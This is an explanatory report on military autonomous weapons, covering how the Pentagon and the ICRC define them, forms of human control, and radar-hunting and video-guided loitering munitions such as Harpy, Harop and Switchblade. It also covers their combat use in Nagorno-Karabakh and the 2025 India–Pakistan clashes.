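# Military AI systems in use: attack drones, autonomous aircraft and battlefield command software, and who controls them

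## What makes a weapon autonomous, and where people can control it

Military AI systems include attack drones that steer themselves onto a target, weapons that hunt radars, aircraft that fly without a pilot, and software that gathers sensor readings and proposes what to strike. Some of this technology is decades old, but its use on this scale is new. Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Systems vary widely in how much of an attack people leave to the machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, reports that international forums have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

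### One attack, step by step

Military planners divide an attack into a targeting cycle, or kill chain, of six steps: find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess. People and machines shared this work in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones. Operators chose the final target groups by hand on their screens, as Noah Tan recounts in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). Each drone also carried software that could correct its course after the radio link failed, pick out and rank targets in the camera picture, and set off the charge on impact.

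Planners can find a fixed target, such as an airfield, on a map before launch. If the target moves or hides, a machine can do the searching, as when a drone circles until its receiver detects a radar. Identification means working out what the object in view is. In Spiderweb, the operators did part of this work and the drones' image recognition did part. Tracking means following the same object while the drone moves and the picture shakes. Onboard software suits this job because it keeps working when jamming (deliberate radio interference) cuts the link to the pilot.

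The operators still decided whether to attack, but a Spiderweb drone could finish the strike on its own. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a typical strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using its camera feed: the pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. After a strike, someone usually studies video or satellite pictures to assess the damage, and software can help by comparing images from before and after.

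People and software divided the work differently in another strike, with people choosing the place and software choosing the object to hit there. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, relaying a New York Times report in Asia Times, write that the drone's program sent it towards the station and that, on the approach, an AI system picked the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks.

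### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation means that a machine carries out a set task by a fixed rule, as cruise control holds a car at one speed. Autonomy is a relation between a machine and its user in which the machine performs some function, such as flying or firing, with no further input from a person. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of software techniques. The most important here is machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, such as thousands of pictures of tanks, instead of following rules written by an engineer, as older programs do.

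Weapons can be autonomous without AI. Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radars in the early 1990s. A receiver that matches radio signals against a stored pattern is enough for that job. Just Security's Tan considers the Harpy arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a defence official who expected some future autonomous weapons not to use AI either. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, describes autonomy as a capability that AI enables, which is true of many recent drones.

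A drone with extensive AI can also leave every attack decision to a person. The American company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups with the help of its Lattice software. Anduril has marketed the Altius as able to run the whole mission while an operator supervises. In practice the operator must make the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Tan cites. A change of procedure or settings could remove that person from the decision without visibly changing the aircraft.

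### What the Pentagon and the Red Cross count as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy better known as Directive 3000.09, provides the most widely used definitions. Under the policy, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once a person activates it, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Selecting means picking out a particular target, and engaging means using force against it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without waiting for an operator's input.

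A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a particular set of things, such as one flight of enemy aircraft or one formation of tanks. A class of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. If an operator picks out four tanks beside a bridge, the weapon sent to attack them is semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if the operator told it to hit any tank of that model in the valley and left it to find one.

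The Department of Defense allows semi-autonomous weapons to acquire, track and identify potential targets on their own, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the final approach. It defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", and much of the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on those two words. Software identifies a potential target when it labels a shape as a tank and selects a target when it labels that tank as the one to hit, but an outside observer may be unable to tell which it has done.

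The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, bases its definition on the same two functions and also describes what triggers an attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon attacks when a sensor reading matches a target profile, which is a general pattern such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon knows the pattern but may not know which object will match it, or when. The definition's scope matters to any future treaty. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow the description of autonomous weapons in a UN expert group's draft report, because the provisions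 that follow depend on it.

The ICRC counts a landmine as an autonomous weapon, though an "unsophisticated" one, because after a soldier arms it, the weight of whoever steps on it sets it off. The American definition might cover mines too, but the Pentagon excludes them from its directive, along with unguided munitions and those that an operator guides by hand.

Homing missiles are harder to classify. Some lock on to a target only after launch, when a seeker in the nose switches on and searches for one. The Department of Defense treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. The classification therefore depends on tactics as well as on the missile. The same missile would start to look autonomous if the crew fired it towards a stretch of sea with unknown ships in it. The ICRC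 does not count "locking on" to a pre-defined target as autonomy, so it would not consider a missile autonomous for homing in on a target it was given before launch. A missile that searches for a match after launch is closer to the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon.

Whether a weapon is autonomous does not determine whether anyone can still stop it. When a drone operator marks a vehicle on camera, the drone's software steers the final dive even if jamming cuts the link. Because a person selected the target, the Pentagon classes the drone as semi-autonomous, and the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes it. But nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost, while the crew of a supervised autonomous gun can switch it off during an attack.

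The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify under either definition. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software chose only where on it to strike, but if the target was the tanks, the software selected them. Under the American definition, the reported facts support either reading. Under the ICRC's, the drone seems closer to autonomous, because it recognised the tanks by a general pattern without anyone intervening, but one could still argue that someone had fixed the target in advance.

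### Approval, veto and limits set before launch

It helps to ask what happens if the person responsible does nothing.

| Form of control | If the person does nothing | Last chance to prevent the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No attack | The moment before saying yes, or later if the link holds and the weapon can break off | A pilot-flown attack drone |
| Veto | The attack goes ahead | Any time before the weapon fires, or before impact if it accepts a recall | A ship's gun in automatic mode |
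| Limits set before launch | The attack goes ahead | The launch itself | A radar-hunting drone with no recall link |

A single weapon can move between these forms. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to defend ships against missiles and aircraft. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can turn on an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a crew could handle (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The gun then fires unless someone stops it. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, counts switching modes as human judgement. That is fair, but the operator is judging the overall situation, before knowing which missile the gun will fire at next.

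An operator can veto an attack only with enough time and, if far from the weapon, a working link. If either is missing, people control only what they set beforehand: the area where the weapon may search, how long it may search, and the target profile its sensors match. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its target where radio does not work. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. He compares it to today's AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, and says the only difference is a smarter seeker. The comparison holds for the moment of launch, but a smarter seeker may also search a larger area for more kinds of target, in which case the person who fires it knows less about what it will hit.

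According to the ICRC, armed forces generally aim autonomous weapons only at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly use them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. In almost all cases, an operator watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, since armies have scattered them with far less restraint and a mine can stay active indefinitely. The Department of Defense requires American systems to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator for more input, though they can ask only if they have a radio link.

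The form of human control can change during a single attack. The pilot of a small attack drone approves a target and may be able to call off the attack during the dive, for as long as the video link lasts. Once the link drops, the only remaining control is the target lock the pilot set. A system's brochure may describe only one of these stages.

### Why the "loop" phrases mislead

Officials and journalists usually talk about a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. They correspond roughly to human approval, human veto and limits set before launch, but they can be ambiguous because "the loop" can refer to different things.

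DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but on the loop, watching, if it means only the control of speed and distance. People disagree even more about military examples. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers a person out of the loop if they give only the initial order, and the jurist James Baker, who holds that a person is always in the loop because someone wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine.

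His second complaint is that the phrases set no standard for what the person does. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but has very little time to do so, and a former operator quoted in the article described the task as pressing a button to authorise the weapon. An operator who understands the radar picture and one who presses the button whenever a light comes on are both "in the loop". The terms "approval" and "veto" specify what happens if the person does nothing, but they also leave open how much the person knows and how long the person has to decide.

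Discussing control in terms of loops also draws attention to the last person in the chain and away from those who built the system. DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The design of a targeting screen may similarly make an operator more likely to approve the wrong target.

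Horowitz objects for a different reason. He thinks the phrases suggest that a person continuously watches each weapon, which does not happen even with ordinary guided missiles. The phrases have also misled senior officers about their own rules. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said he thought having a person in the decision to use lethal force was well within existing policy, and a news outlet reported this as an official requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that Directive 3000.09 contains neither the phrase "human in the loop" nor that requirement. The Pentagon asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DiNapoli would replace the loop phrases with meaningful human control, a standard from arms-control debate that Horowitz thinks demands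 more supervision than existing weapons receive.

### Is command software a weapon?

All these definitions were developed for explosive weapons. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which reopened the question of whether the definitions should also cover software that directs weapons from a command post.

Bondar and Mande of CSIS would extend the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or part of the software that commands one. They argue that the directive defines these weapons by their function, which command software increasingly performs as it combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and works out when and what to strike. They expect it to do so soon without a human operator. If the definition covers only the drone,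 they say, the software that makes the lethal decision will escape the testing and accountability that the memorandum is meant to create.

An oddity in the directive's current text supports them. The Department of Defense lists pointing out potential targets to an operator and ranking selected targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon system may do. But the directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". A ranking program therefore clearly falls under the directive when it is inside a missile launcher, but may not when it runs on a headquarters server.

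The CSIS proposal can be read narrowly or broadly, however. Its definition would exclude software that proposes targets to an officer who must approve each one, because a person still intervenes. But Bondar and Mande also say that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which could include a great deal of intelligence software that never gives a weapon an order. The narrow reading adds less than it seems to, because a program that assigns targets to drones and launches them on its own already forms, together with those drones, something very like an autonomous weapon system under the current text. The main question left to settle is how much of the software counts as part of a "weapon system."

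In Just Security, Tan proposes a smaller change. He would keep the categories but define their limits more clearly, starting with the specific target group. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one, because the operator selected a formation that no longer exists. If the swarm then attacks in breach of the law of war, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would answer for it. Tan also wants the update to classify AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps of a task. Scale AI, for example, has described agents that would draw up courses of action for commanders. Much as CSIS does, Tan accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected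 machines than in any one weapon, but he would sort such systems into categories by how people use them and leave the central term unchanged.

The ICRC excludes computer tools that support human decisions from its definition of autonomous weapons. Its published answers on military AI list these tools as a separate danger, partly because their output can be unreliable and unpredictable. The separation is useful because a rule for a gun that fires by itself gives an officer little guidance on how to check a list of suggested targets. Such lists are likely to become more important. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which relays Bloomberg's reading of internal documents.

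Most of these proposals do not cover an officer under time pressure who accepts one suggested target after another, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Because a person has formally selected every target, the attack is not autonomous under the directive, the ICRC's definition or the wording that CSIS proposes, even if the officer read no further than the first line of the screen.

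## Weapons that attack a type of signal: the radar-hunting drones Harpy and Harop

Ground-based air defences depend on radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes from aircraft. Missile crews use these echoes to aim. An attacker who wants to fly over the area will try to disable the radars first, which air forces call suppression of enemy air defences. Suppression can work without destroying anything, because a crew that fears an attack may switch its radar off, leaving it temporarily useless.

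Every pulse reveals a radar's position, and an ordinary anti-radar missile steers towards the source. The missile flies for a few minutes at most. If the radar's crew switches it off in time, the missile loses the signal, and the crew can switch the radar on again once the missile has come down. Newer missiles can store the location of the signal's source, which works against a stationary radar but less well against one on a truck.

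Harpy, a propeller-driven drone from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), closes off that escape by staying overhead. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can circle an area before it dives, with an advertised endurance of nine hours. A radar crew underneath it can transmit and risk attack, or stay off the air. If the crew stays off the air, the drone has suppressed the radar without hitting it. IAI developed Harpy in the 1980s to take over this work from combat aircraft, according to Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, an article that reads like the company's own account.

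### A Harpy mission from start to finish

The most useful public description is in Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), which covers 24 weapons. They worked from brochures, official releases and press reports, and they warn that their entries are indicative because they have neither used these weapons nor seen them tested.

Before launch, people define a loitering area and a target profile, which is the set of radio frequencies that the drone's receiver should look for. The crew then launches the drone from a canister on a truck, and it flies itself to the area, which can be up to 200 kilometres away. There it circles while the receiver compares incoming signals with the stored ones. When one matches, the drone homes in on the emitter, dives and explodes without anyone having to approve the attack.

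If the radar goes silent during the attack, Harpy breaks off and returns to its circling pattern. A later version, Harpy NG, can also be set to attack a secondary target or ditch in a preselected place if it finds nothing on its mission.

The last human decision is therefore the launch. The word "abort" in the sales material can suggest otherwise, but the drone aborts in response to the radar signal disappearing, not to a human command. If a bus carrying schoolchildren stops beside the radar, the signal does not change and the drone continues its dive.

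The limits determine how much the commander decides in that last decision. If a commander knows where a particular radar is and draws the search area tightly around it, the commander has come close to selecting the target, and the drone only has to wait for the radar to transmit. On its website, IAI advertises a much looser use, in which Harpy is launched "without prior intelligence on the target’s location". A commander who uses it this way chooses a type of radar and a region, and the first matching signal determines which radar the drone attacks. This is very close to the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon.

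IAI's one-page brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the drone a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) repeats a caution from the ICRC that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded weapons such as Harpy in an autonomous mode. IAI has developed a data link that lets a distant operator designate targets for Harpy, so operators may have more control over a Harpy in service than the brochure suggests.

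The weapon has still spread. Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users besides Israel. Taiwan planned to build 104 Chien Hsiang drones, which analysts call a near-copy, though the developer says the resemblance is a coincidence. In June 2026 the American company Palladyne AI agreed with IAI to manufacture Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy and market them to the US military (Singsit, 2026, *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*). Palladyne AI keeps the words "fully autonomous" in its sales pitch, and Directive 3000.09 would apply to the weapon if the US bought it.

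### Adding a camera: Harop and Mini Harpy

Harop is a larger drone developed from Harpy, with a day and infrared camera and a two-way data link. It flies itself to a holding area. An operator then directs it towards the target area, picks out a target on the video and orders the attack. The drone tracks the target and dives. This is control by approval, and the operator can also call off an attack under way.

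The camera also widens the choice of targets. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), another brochure, lists command posts, supply depots, tanks and unmanned boats alongside air defences. An operator can see these targets even when they transmit nothing. Switching off a radar therefore gives little protection against a weapon with a camera, if the operator can find the radar in the picture.

An operator can approve an attack only while the communication link to the drone works. Resistance to satellite navigation jamming keeps Harop on course but does not restore lost video, although IAI says that Harop copes with communication problems because it is immune to such jamming.

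Sources disagree about whether Harop can also home on radar signals by itself. The Naval News article says the camera replaced the radio receiver, and the brochure lists only the camera. But Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, say Harop has passive radar homing, and so do several analysts whom Watts and Bode quote. Different customers may have different versions, or writers may have mistakenly attributed Harpy's features to its successor. The manufacturer's description is the better guide to the standard model. The disagreement matters for human control because a Harop with a radar seeker could in principle attack without an operator, as Harpy does.

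Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, carries both a radio receiver and a camera. In one mode it attacks transmitting targets on its own. In the other, the receiver detects a signal and points the camera at the source, and an operator looks at the picture before approving the attack. IAI told Janes, a defence publisher, that operators keep control "up to the last moment". IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) promises both "automatic search and engagement" of targets of all types and a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage. Both can be true because users choose the mode.

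| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Radio receiver | Camera | Both |
| Advertised endurance | 9 hours | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| What settles the target | A match with stored frequencies | An operator's choice on video | Either, depending on the mode |
| Last chance to prevent the attack | The launch | During the attack, if the link holds | The launch in autonomous mode; during the attack with an operator |

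An IAI executive said the company designed Mini Harpy for fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. A person may not react before such a short transmission stops, which is a reason to use the automatic mode. The camera also helps, because it can keep a vehicle in view after the signal stops and give the operator more time to react.

### Combat use, and how much of it is established

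IAI credits both Harpy and Harop with "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no figures, and the public record of their combat use is patchier than this claim suggests.

Harop may have first been used in combat in 2016, when Azerbaijan reportedly launched it against Armenian forces. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that one hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. If this account is right, an operator presumably chose the bus on video, since a bus emits no radar signal.

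The evidence is better for the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan used loitering munitions against radars and missile launchers, and Barrie and colleagues report that these weapons destroyed an S-300, a long-range air defence system, near the village of Shushikend. Armenia reportedly lost 60 air defence missile systems of various types in the first two weeks. Azerbaijan also sent old An-2 aircraft towards Armenian positions as decoys. Their crews parachuted out after take-off, and the empty aircraft flew on to try to get Armenian radar operators to track them, which would expose the radars' positions.

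An adviser to Azerbaijan's president said that Harop had been very effective in this war, and there is little reason to doubt that Azerbaijan used it, but its share of the damage is unclear. Barrie and colleagues list four types of loitering munition in Azerbaijan's inventory and do not say which of them hit the S-300. Turkish-made TB2 drones, which fire missiles and fly home, also attacked radars. In *When Strategy Met Geopolitics* (Naik and Fontanellaz, 2026), the Swiss military historian Adrien Fontanellaz treats drones as one part of a larger operation with artillery, jamming and about 1,000 sorties by piloted aircraft. The London study had described only limited use of piloted combat aircraft, so the relative importance of drones and piloted aircraft is unsettled. Watts and Bode do not list Azerbaijan among Harpy's users. The war is therefore good evidence that loitering munitions can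 break up an air defence network, but it provides little evidence about letting a machine choose the radar.

India's attacks on Pakistani air defences in May 2025 are the more relevant case, because India owns both weapons. On the morning of 8 May, PIB (2025), the Indian government's press office, announced that the armed forces had targeted air defence radars at several places in Pakistan. India did not say which weapons it had used, as The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* notes. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early assessment from a Washington think tank, finds overwhelming evidence from videos and debris that the attack took place, but states only that India "reportedly" used a mix of Harpy and Harop. It describes debris recovered in Pakistan that was consistent with both, along with pieces of Banshee target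 drones that had probably served as decoys.

The damage is harder to establish. India claimed to have neutralised an air defence radar at Lahore. Pakistan's military spokesman admitted that one drone had "partially succeeded" near the city and injured four soldiers, according to Dawn's *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble*, and Pakistan also acknowledged partial damage to equipment. These admissions deserve more weight than either government's claims of success because they went against Pakistan's own interest. India said it attacked four sites and destroyed one radar on the second night, while Pakistan said it shot down 48 drones. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, considers the public evidence for the second night thinner.

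Fontanellaz published a longer study of the fighting in January 2026. According to India TV's *India's air superiority coerced Pakistan into a ceasefire during Operation Sindoor* (2026), he counted eight air defence sites struck on 8 May and four the next day, and cited visual evidence that at least two early-warning radars, at Chunian and Pasrur, were out of action. He also wrote that several undamaged radars stopped transmitting to avoid attack. Ladwig, who draws partly on the same study, reports that Harpy attacks encouraged Pakistani crews to limit their transmissions. If so, the Harpy also suppressed radars it did not hit, as it was designed to do. Outsiders can confirm damage from satellite photographs far more easily than they can establish why a working radar stopped transmitting.

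None of these accounts establishes which drone hit which radar, or whether an operator approved the attack. Debris can identify an aircraft but not the mode it was flying in. A Harpy may have picked out a Pakistani radar with no person involved after launch, or Harops under an operator's control may have done all the damage. The first case would be one of the clearest combat uses of an autonomous weapon so far.

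### How often would such a weapon match the wrong thing?

A commander who launches a Harpy over a wide area accepts some risk that the receiver will match a signal from something else. A simple formula shows what that risk depends on:

Expected wrong matches = unintended emitters per square kilometre × area searched × chance that one of them falsely matches

In an example with invented numbers, a drone searches a square 20 kilometres on each side, or 400 square kilometres. The area holds 0.02 unintended emitters per square kilometre, or eight in all, which might be ships' radars, weather radars or an airport's. Each has a 1 percent chance of resembling the stored profile closely enough to trigger an attack. On average, this gives 0.02 × 400 × 0.01 = 0.08 wrong matches per mission, or eight in every hundred missions. The number of wrong strikes would be somewhat lower, because a drone that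 finds the right radar first destroys itself there.

Halving the area to 200 square kilometres halves the expected number to 0.04. Halving each side of the square instead cuts the area to a quarter and the expected number to 0.02. Limiting the area is an important form of control because it reduces this number without requiring a better receiver.

If the commander has no idea where in the square the enemy radar is, however, halving the search area halves both the expected number of wrong matches and the chance of finding the radar, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio improves only if the commander has some information about where the radar is. If scouts are 90 percent sure that it is in the northern half, searching that half alone removes half the expected errors and only a tenth of the chance of success. A commander who launches "without prior intelligence" gives up this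 advantage.

The formula also treats emitters as evenly spread, but they tend to cluster around ports, airports and towns. If six of the eight are near an airport in the eastern half of the square, leaving out that half cuts the expected errors from 0.08 to 0.02, while leaving out the western half cuts them only to 0.06. The count should also include everything that transmits while the drone is overhead, so it will usually be higher for nine hours of circling than for one.

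In a large attack, drones that share a stored radar profile do not make errors independently. If ten drones carry the same profile and a harbour radar resembles it, several may dive on that radar. The average number of errors over many missions could stay low even if one bad profile caused several in a single night.

Bode and Watts recommend limits on the area and duration of such attacks, and want states to keep loitering munitions that work as autonomous weapons out of populated areas. The arithmetic directly supports limiting area and duration. It also supports keeping these weapons out of populated areas, which have more emitters, but the danger to people nearby is a stronger reason.

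### Is a radar a safe target for a machine to choose?

Radars seem to be the strongest case for letting a weapon select its own target. Lawyers call an air defence radar a military objective by nature, meaning that its military character does not depend on its current use, whereas a truck may carry shells or flour. A radar that guides missiles has only that purpose, and its signal is strong evidence that it is being used for it. Bode and Watts, following the ICRC, would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and a radio profile distinguishes radars from civilian objects better than a vehicle's outline would.

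The argument is weaker for radars in general than for those that guide missiles. Some long-range radars, including several in the United States, serve both an air force and civil air traffic control. Destroying one of these also deprives controllers of radar data they use to keep airliners apart.

Even a purely military radar can stand beside a hospital. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, but the drone's receiver provides no information about that harm. Whoever launches the drone must therefore make the assessment in advance, for every place in the search area where a match could occur. The assessment must also remain valid for as long as the drone can circle, and a field hospital can be set up in an afternoon. India's attacks of 8 May included targets in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, and Pakistani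 officials said that a civilian died, though this is unconfirmed. The choice of cities shows that air defences are often where people live.

A neutral country's radar can be the same model as the target, because exporters sell the same models to many armed forces. It would then fit the target's frequency profile, which describes the equipment, not the nationality of its crew. In the calculation above, one such radar would have a chance of matching close to 100 percent instead of 1 percent, which would raise the expected number of wrong matches from 0.08 to about 1.08. A better receiver would only make the match more certain. During the 2020 war, Russia had combat aircraft at a base in Yerevan, the Armenian capital, while Armenia relied on Russian-designed air defences. Its location, not the frequency profile, would have protected a Russian radar there from a weapon searching for the same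 model over Nagorno-Karabakh.

An enemy can also imitate the signal on purpose. Azerbaijan's Turkish-made Koral jamming system, which Barrie and colleagues describe, uses digital radio-frequency memory, a technique for recording a radar's signal and sending back an altered copy. Similar methods can make a cheap transmitter resemble a valuable radar. If this decoy is in an empty field, the attacker wastes a drone. If the defender puts it next to an apartment block, the defender bears much of the blame for any harm to the residents, but the attacker has still launched a weapon that will dive on whatever sends the right signal.

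Mini Harpy's camera would help in some of these cases. An operator who looked before approving the attack might notice the hospital, or see that the supposed radar was a box on a pole. The neutral party's radar would be harder to identify because it looks just like the enemy's from the air.

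## Weapons a person steers to the target: loitering munitions with a video link

Most loitering munitions carry a camera and no radar receiver. A person watches the video, picks a target on a screen and orders the attack, so these weapons need human approval to strike, as Harop does. Many also have a wave-off command, which lets the operator abort the dive after ordering it. The best-known examples are the American Switchblade, the Russian Lancet and the Israeli Hero family. The smallest fit in a soldier's backpack.

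### From launch to impact

The Switchblade 300 weighs about 2.5 kilograms with its launch tube, flies for around 15 minutes and has a range of up to 10 kilometres. *AEROVIRONMENT STORY*, a U.S. Department of Defense account of the company that makes it, describes how a soldier could use the weapon against a sniper around a corner. The soldier launches it, watches live video as it rounds the corner, and flies it into the sniper, or aborts the attack if the sniper has gone.

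Flying the munition takes less skill than flying a model aircraft. An AeroVironment executive quoted by Bode and Watts said the operator only indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies there. Once the operator chooses a target, a tracker follows it, even if it moves, and guides the dive.

William Nichols, who headed the US Army's programme for these weapons, told the defence technology magazine C4ISRNET (2015) that an operator can wave off an attack by pulling back on the joystick at least four seconds before detonation. The weapon then pulls out of its dive, and the operator can send it at another target. The operator can also blow it up in the air. US Army requirements from January 2022, reproduced in GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade*, make this destruct command compulsory. They also call for live video and a way to pass control of a weapon in flight from one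 control unit to another. A soldier who takes over may have missed something the first operator saw.

Despite the name "loitering munition", Nichols said that soldiers should have a good idea of where the target is before they launch a Switchblade, and should not fly it around searching as they would a reconnaissance drone. The larger Switchblade 600, which carries an anti-tank warhead, allows a longer search. On its product page for the current version, *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*, AeroVironment advertises more than 50 minutes in the air and a range of over 110 kilometres.

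Russia's Lancet-3, made by ZALA Aero, weighs 12 kilograms and can fly for 40 minutes. It can reportedly receive target information from a separate reconnaissance drone, and its operator can inspect the target on video before the strike. Bode and Watts describe this inspection but do not mention an option to call off the strike. ZALA also advertises the Lancet-3 as capable of "autonomously locating and striking a given target". "Given" could mean a particular howitzer chosen by a person or any howitzer, and only in the first case does a person choose the target.

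The Israeli company UVision makes the Hero weapons in several sizes. The Hero 30 weighs about 3 kilograms and flies for 30 minutes, while the 40-kilogram Hero 400 can fly for four hours. If the Hero 30's camera shows nothing that needs attacking, the operator can land it and use it again, according to StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2017). Soldiers cannot recover a Switchblade, so an operator who calls off an attack must find another target or destroy a weapon that probably costs around $50,000. This gives the operator a reason to settle for a doubtful target as the battery runs down. A reader raised much the same worry in a comment on Bode and Watts's summary for an ICRC blog.

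### What the operator can see, and when

The operator usually watches the video on a rugged laptop or tablet, which also shows the weapon's height, position and speed. An infrared camera helps at night by showing heat, but the operator cannot tell from a warm shape whether someone is a soldier.

The best view comes too late to use. A weapon diving at 185 kilometres an hour, the top speed AeroVironment advertises for the Switchblade 600 Block 2, covers about 51 metres a second. If its wave-off has the same four-second limit that Nichols gave for the earlier model, the last chance to abort comes about 200 metres from the target. What the operator can make out at that distance depends on the camera:

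Width of the scene = 2 × distance × tan(half the camera's viewing angle)

The table uses invented figures for the camera: a viewing angle of 30 degrees and a picture 1,280 pixels wide. It treats a person as half a metre across.

| Distance to target | Time to impact | Width of the scene | Pixels across a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 19 seconds | 536 m | 1 |
| 500 m | 10 seconds | 268 m | 2 |
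| 200 m | 4 seconds | 107 m | 6 |
| 50 m | 1 second | 27 m | 24 |

At the last moment when the operator can still call off the attack, a person is six pixels wide in the video. The operator might notice that someone is there but could hardly tell a rifle from a shovel. The picture is much clearer three seconds later, but by then it is too late to stop the attack.

A zoom lens shows more detail but narrows the view. At a 10-degree angle of view, a person 200 metres away is 18 pixels wide, but the frame covers only 35 metres at that distance. A child who starts just outside the frame and runs towards the target at four metres a second would be within two metres of it at impact.

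The video also takes time to reach the operator. On its product page, AeroVironment calls the Block 2's data link "low-latency" but gives no figure. If the delay were half a second, the weapon would be about 26 metres closer to the target than it appeared on screen, and the operator would have to decide earlier to compensate.

Even at close range, the video doesn't show everything the operator needs to know. A camera can show a bus or a house without showing who is inside. The operator may also be under fire, because soldiers launch the smaller weapons from close to the front line. Bode and Watts worry that operators there have little time to question a target that the software suggests.

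Jamming can leave an operator with the brief connection needed to approve a target but not the ability to wave off the attack, which requires the link to survive most of the dive.

### The 24 weapons in the Bode and Watts study

Bode and Watts published their study in May 2023 to find out whether decades of added automation had changed how much control people have over each attack. Of the 24 weapons in their catalogue, eight are Israeli and four American. Two each are from China, Russia, Taiwan and Turkey, and one each from Australia, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They favoured established manufacturers, newer exporters and weapons used in combat, but included some that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow. The catalogue names three weapons mainly for attacking radars, nine for armoured vehicles and twelve for people, although its headings give the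 last two totals as eight and thirteen.

The catalogue draws on brochures, official releases, press reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts by people who analyse images from wars. Bode and Watts turned first to manufacturers and ministries where they could, and native speakers helped them with Chinese and Russian material. They also examined how armed forces had used loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

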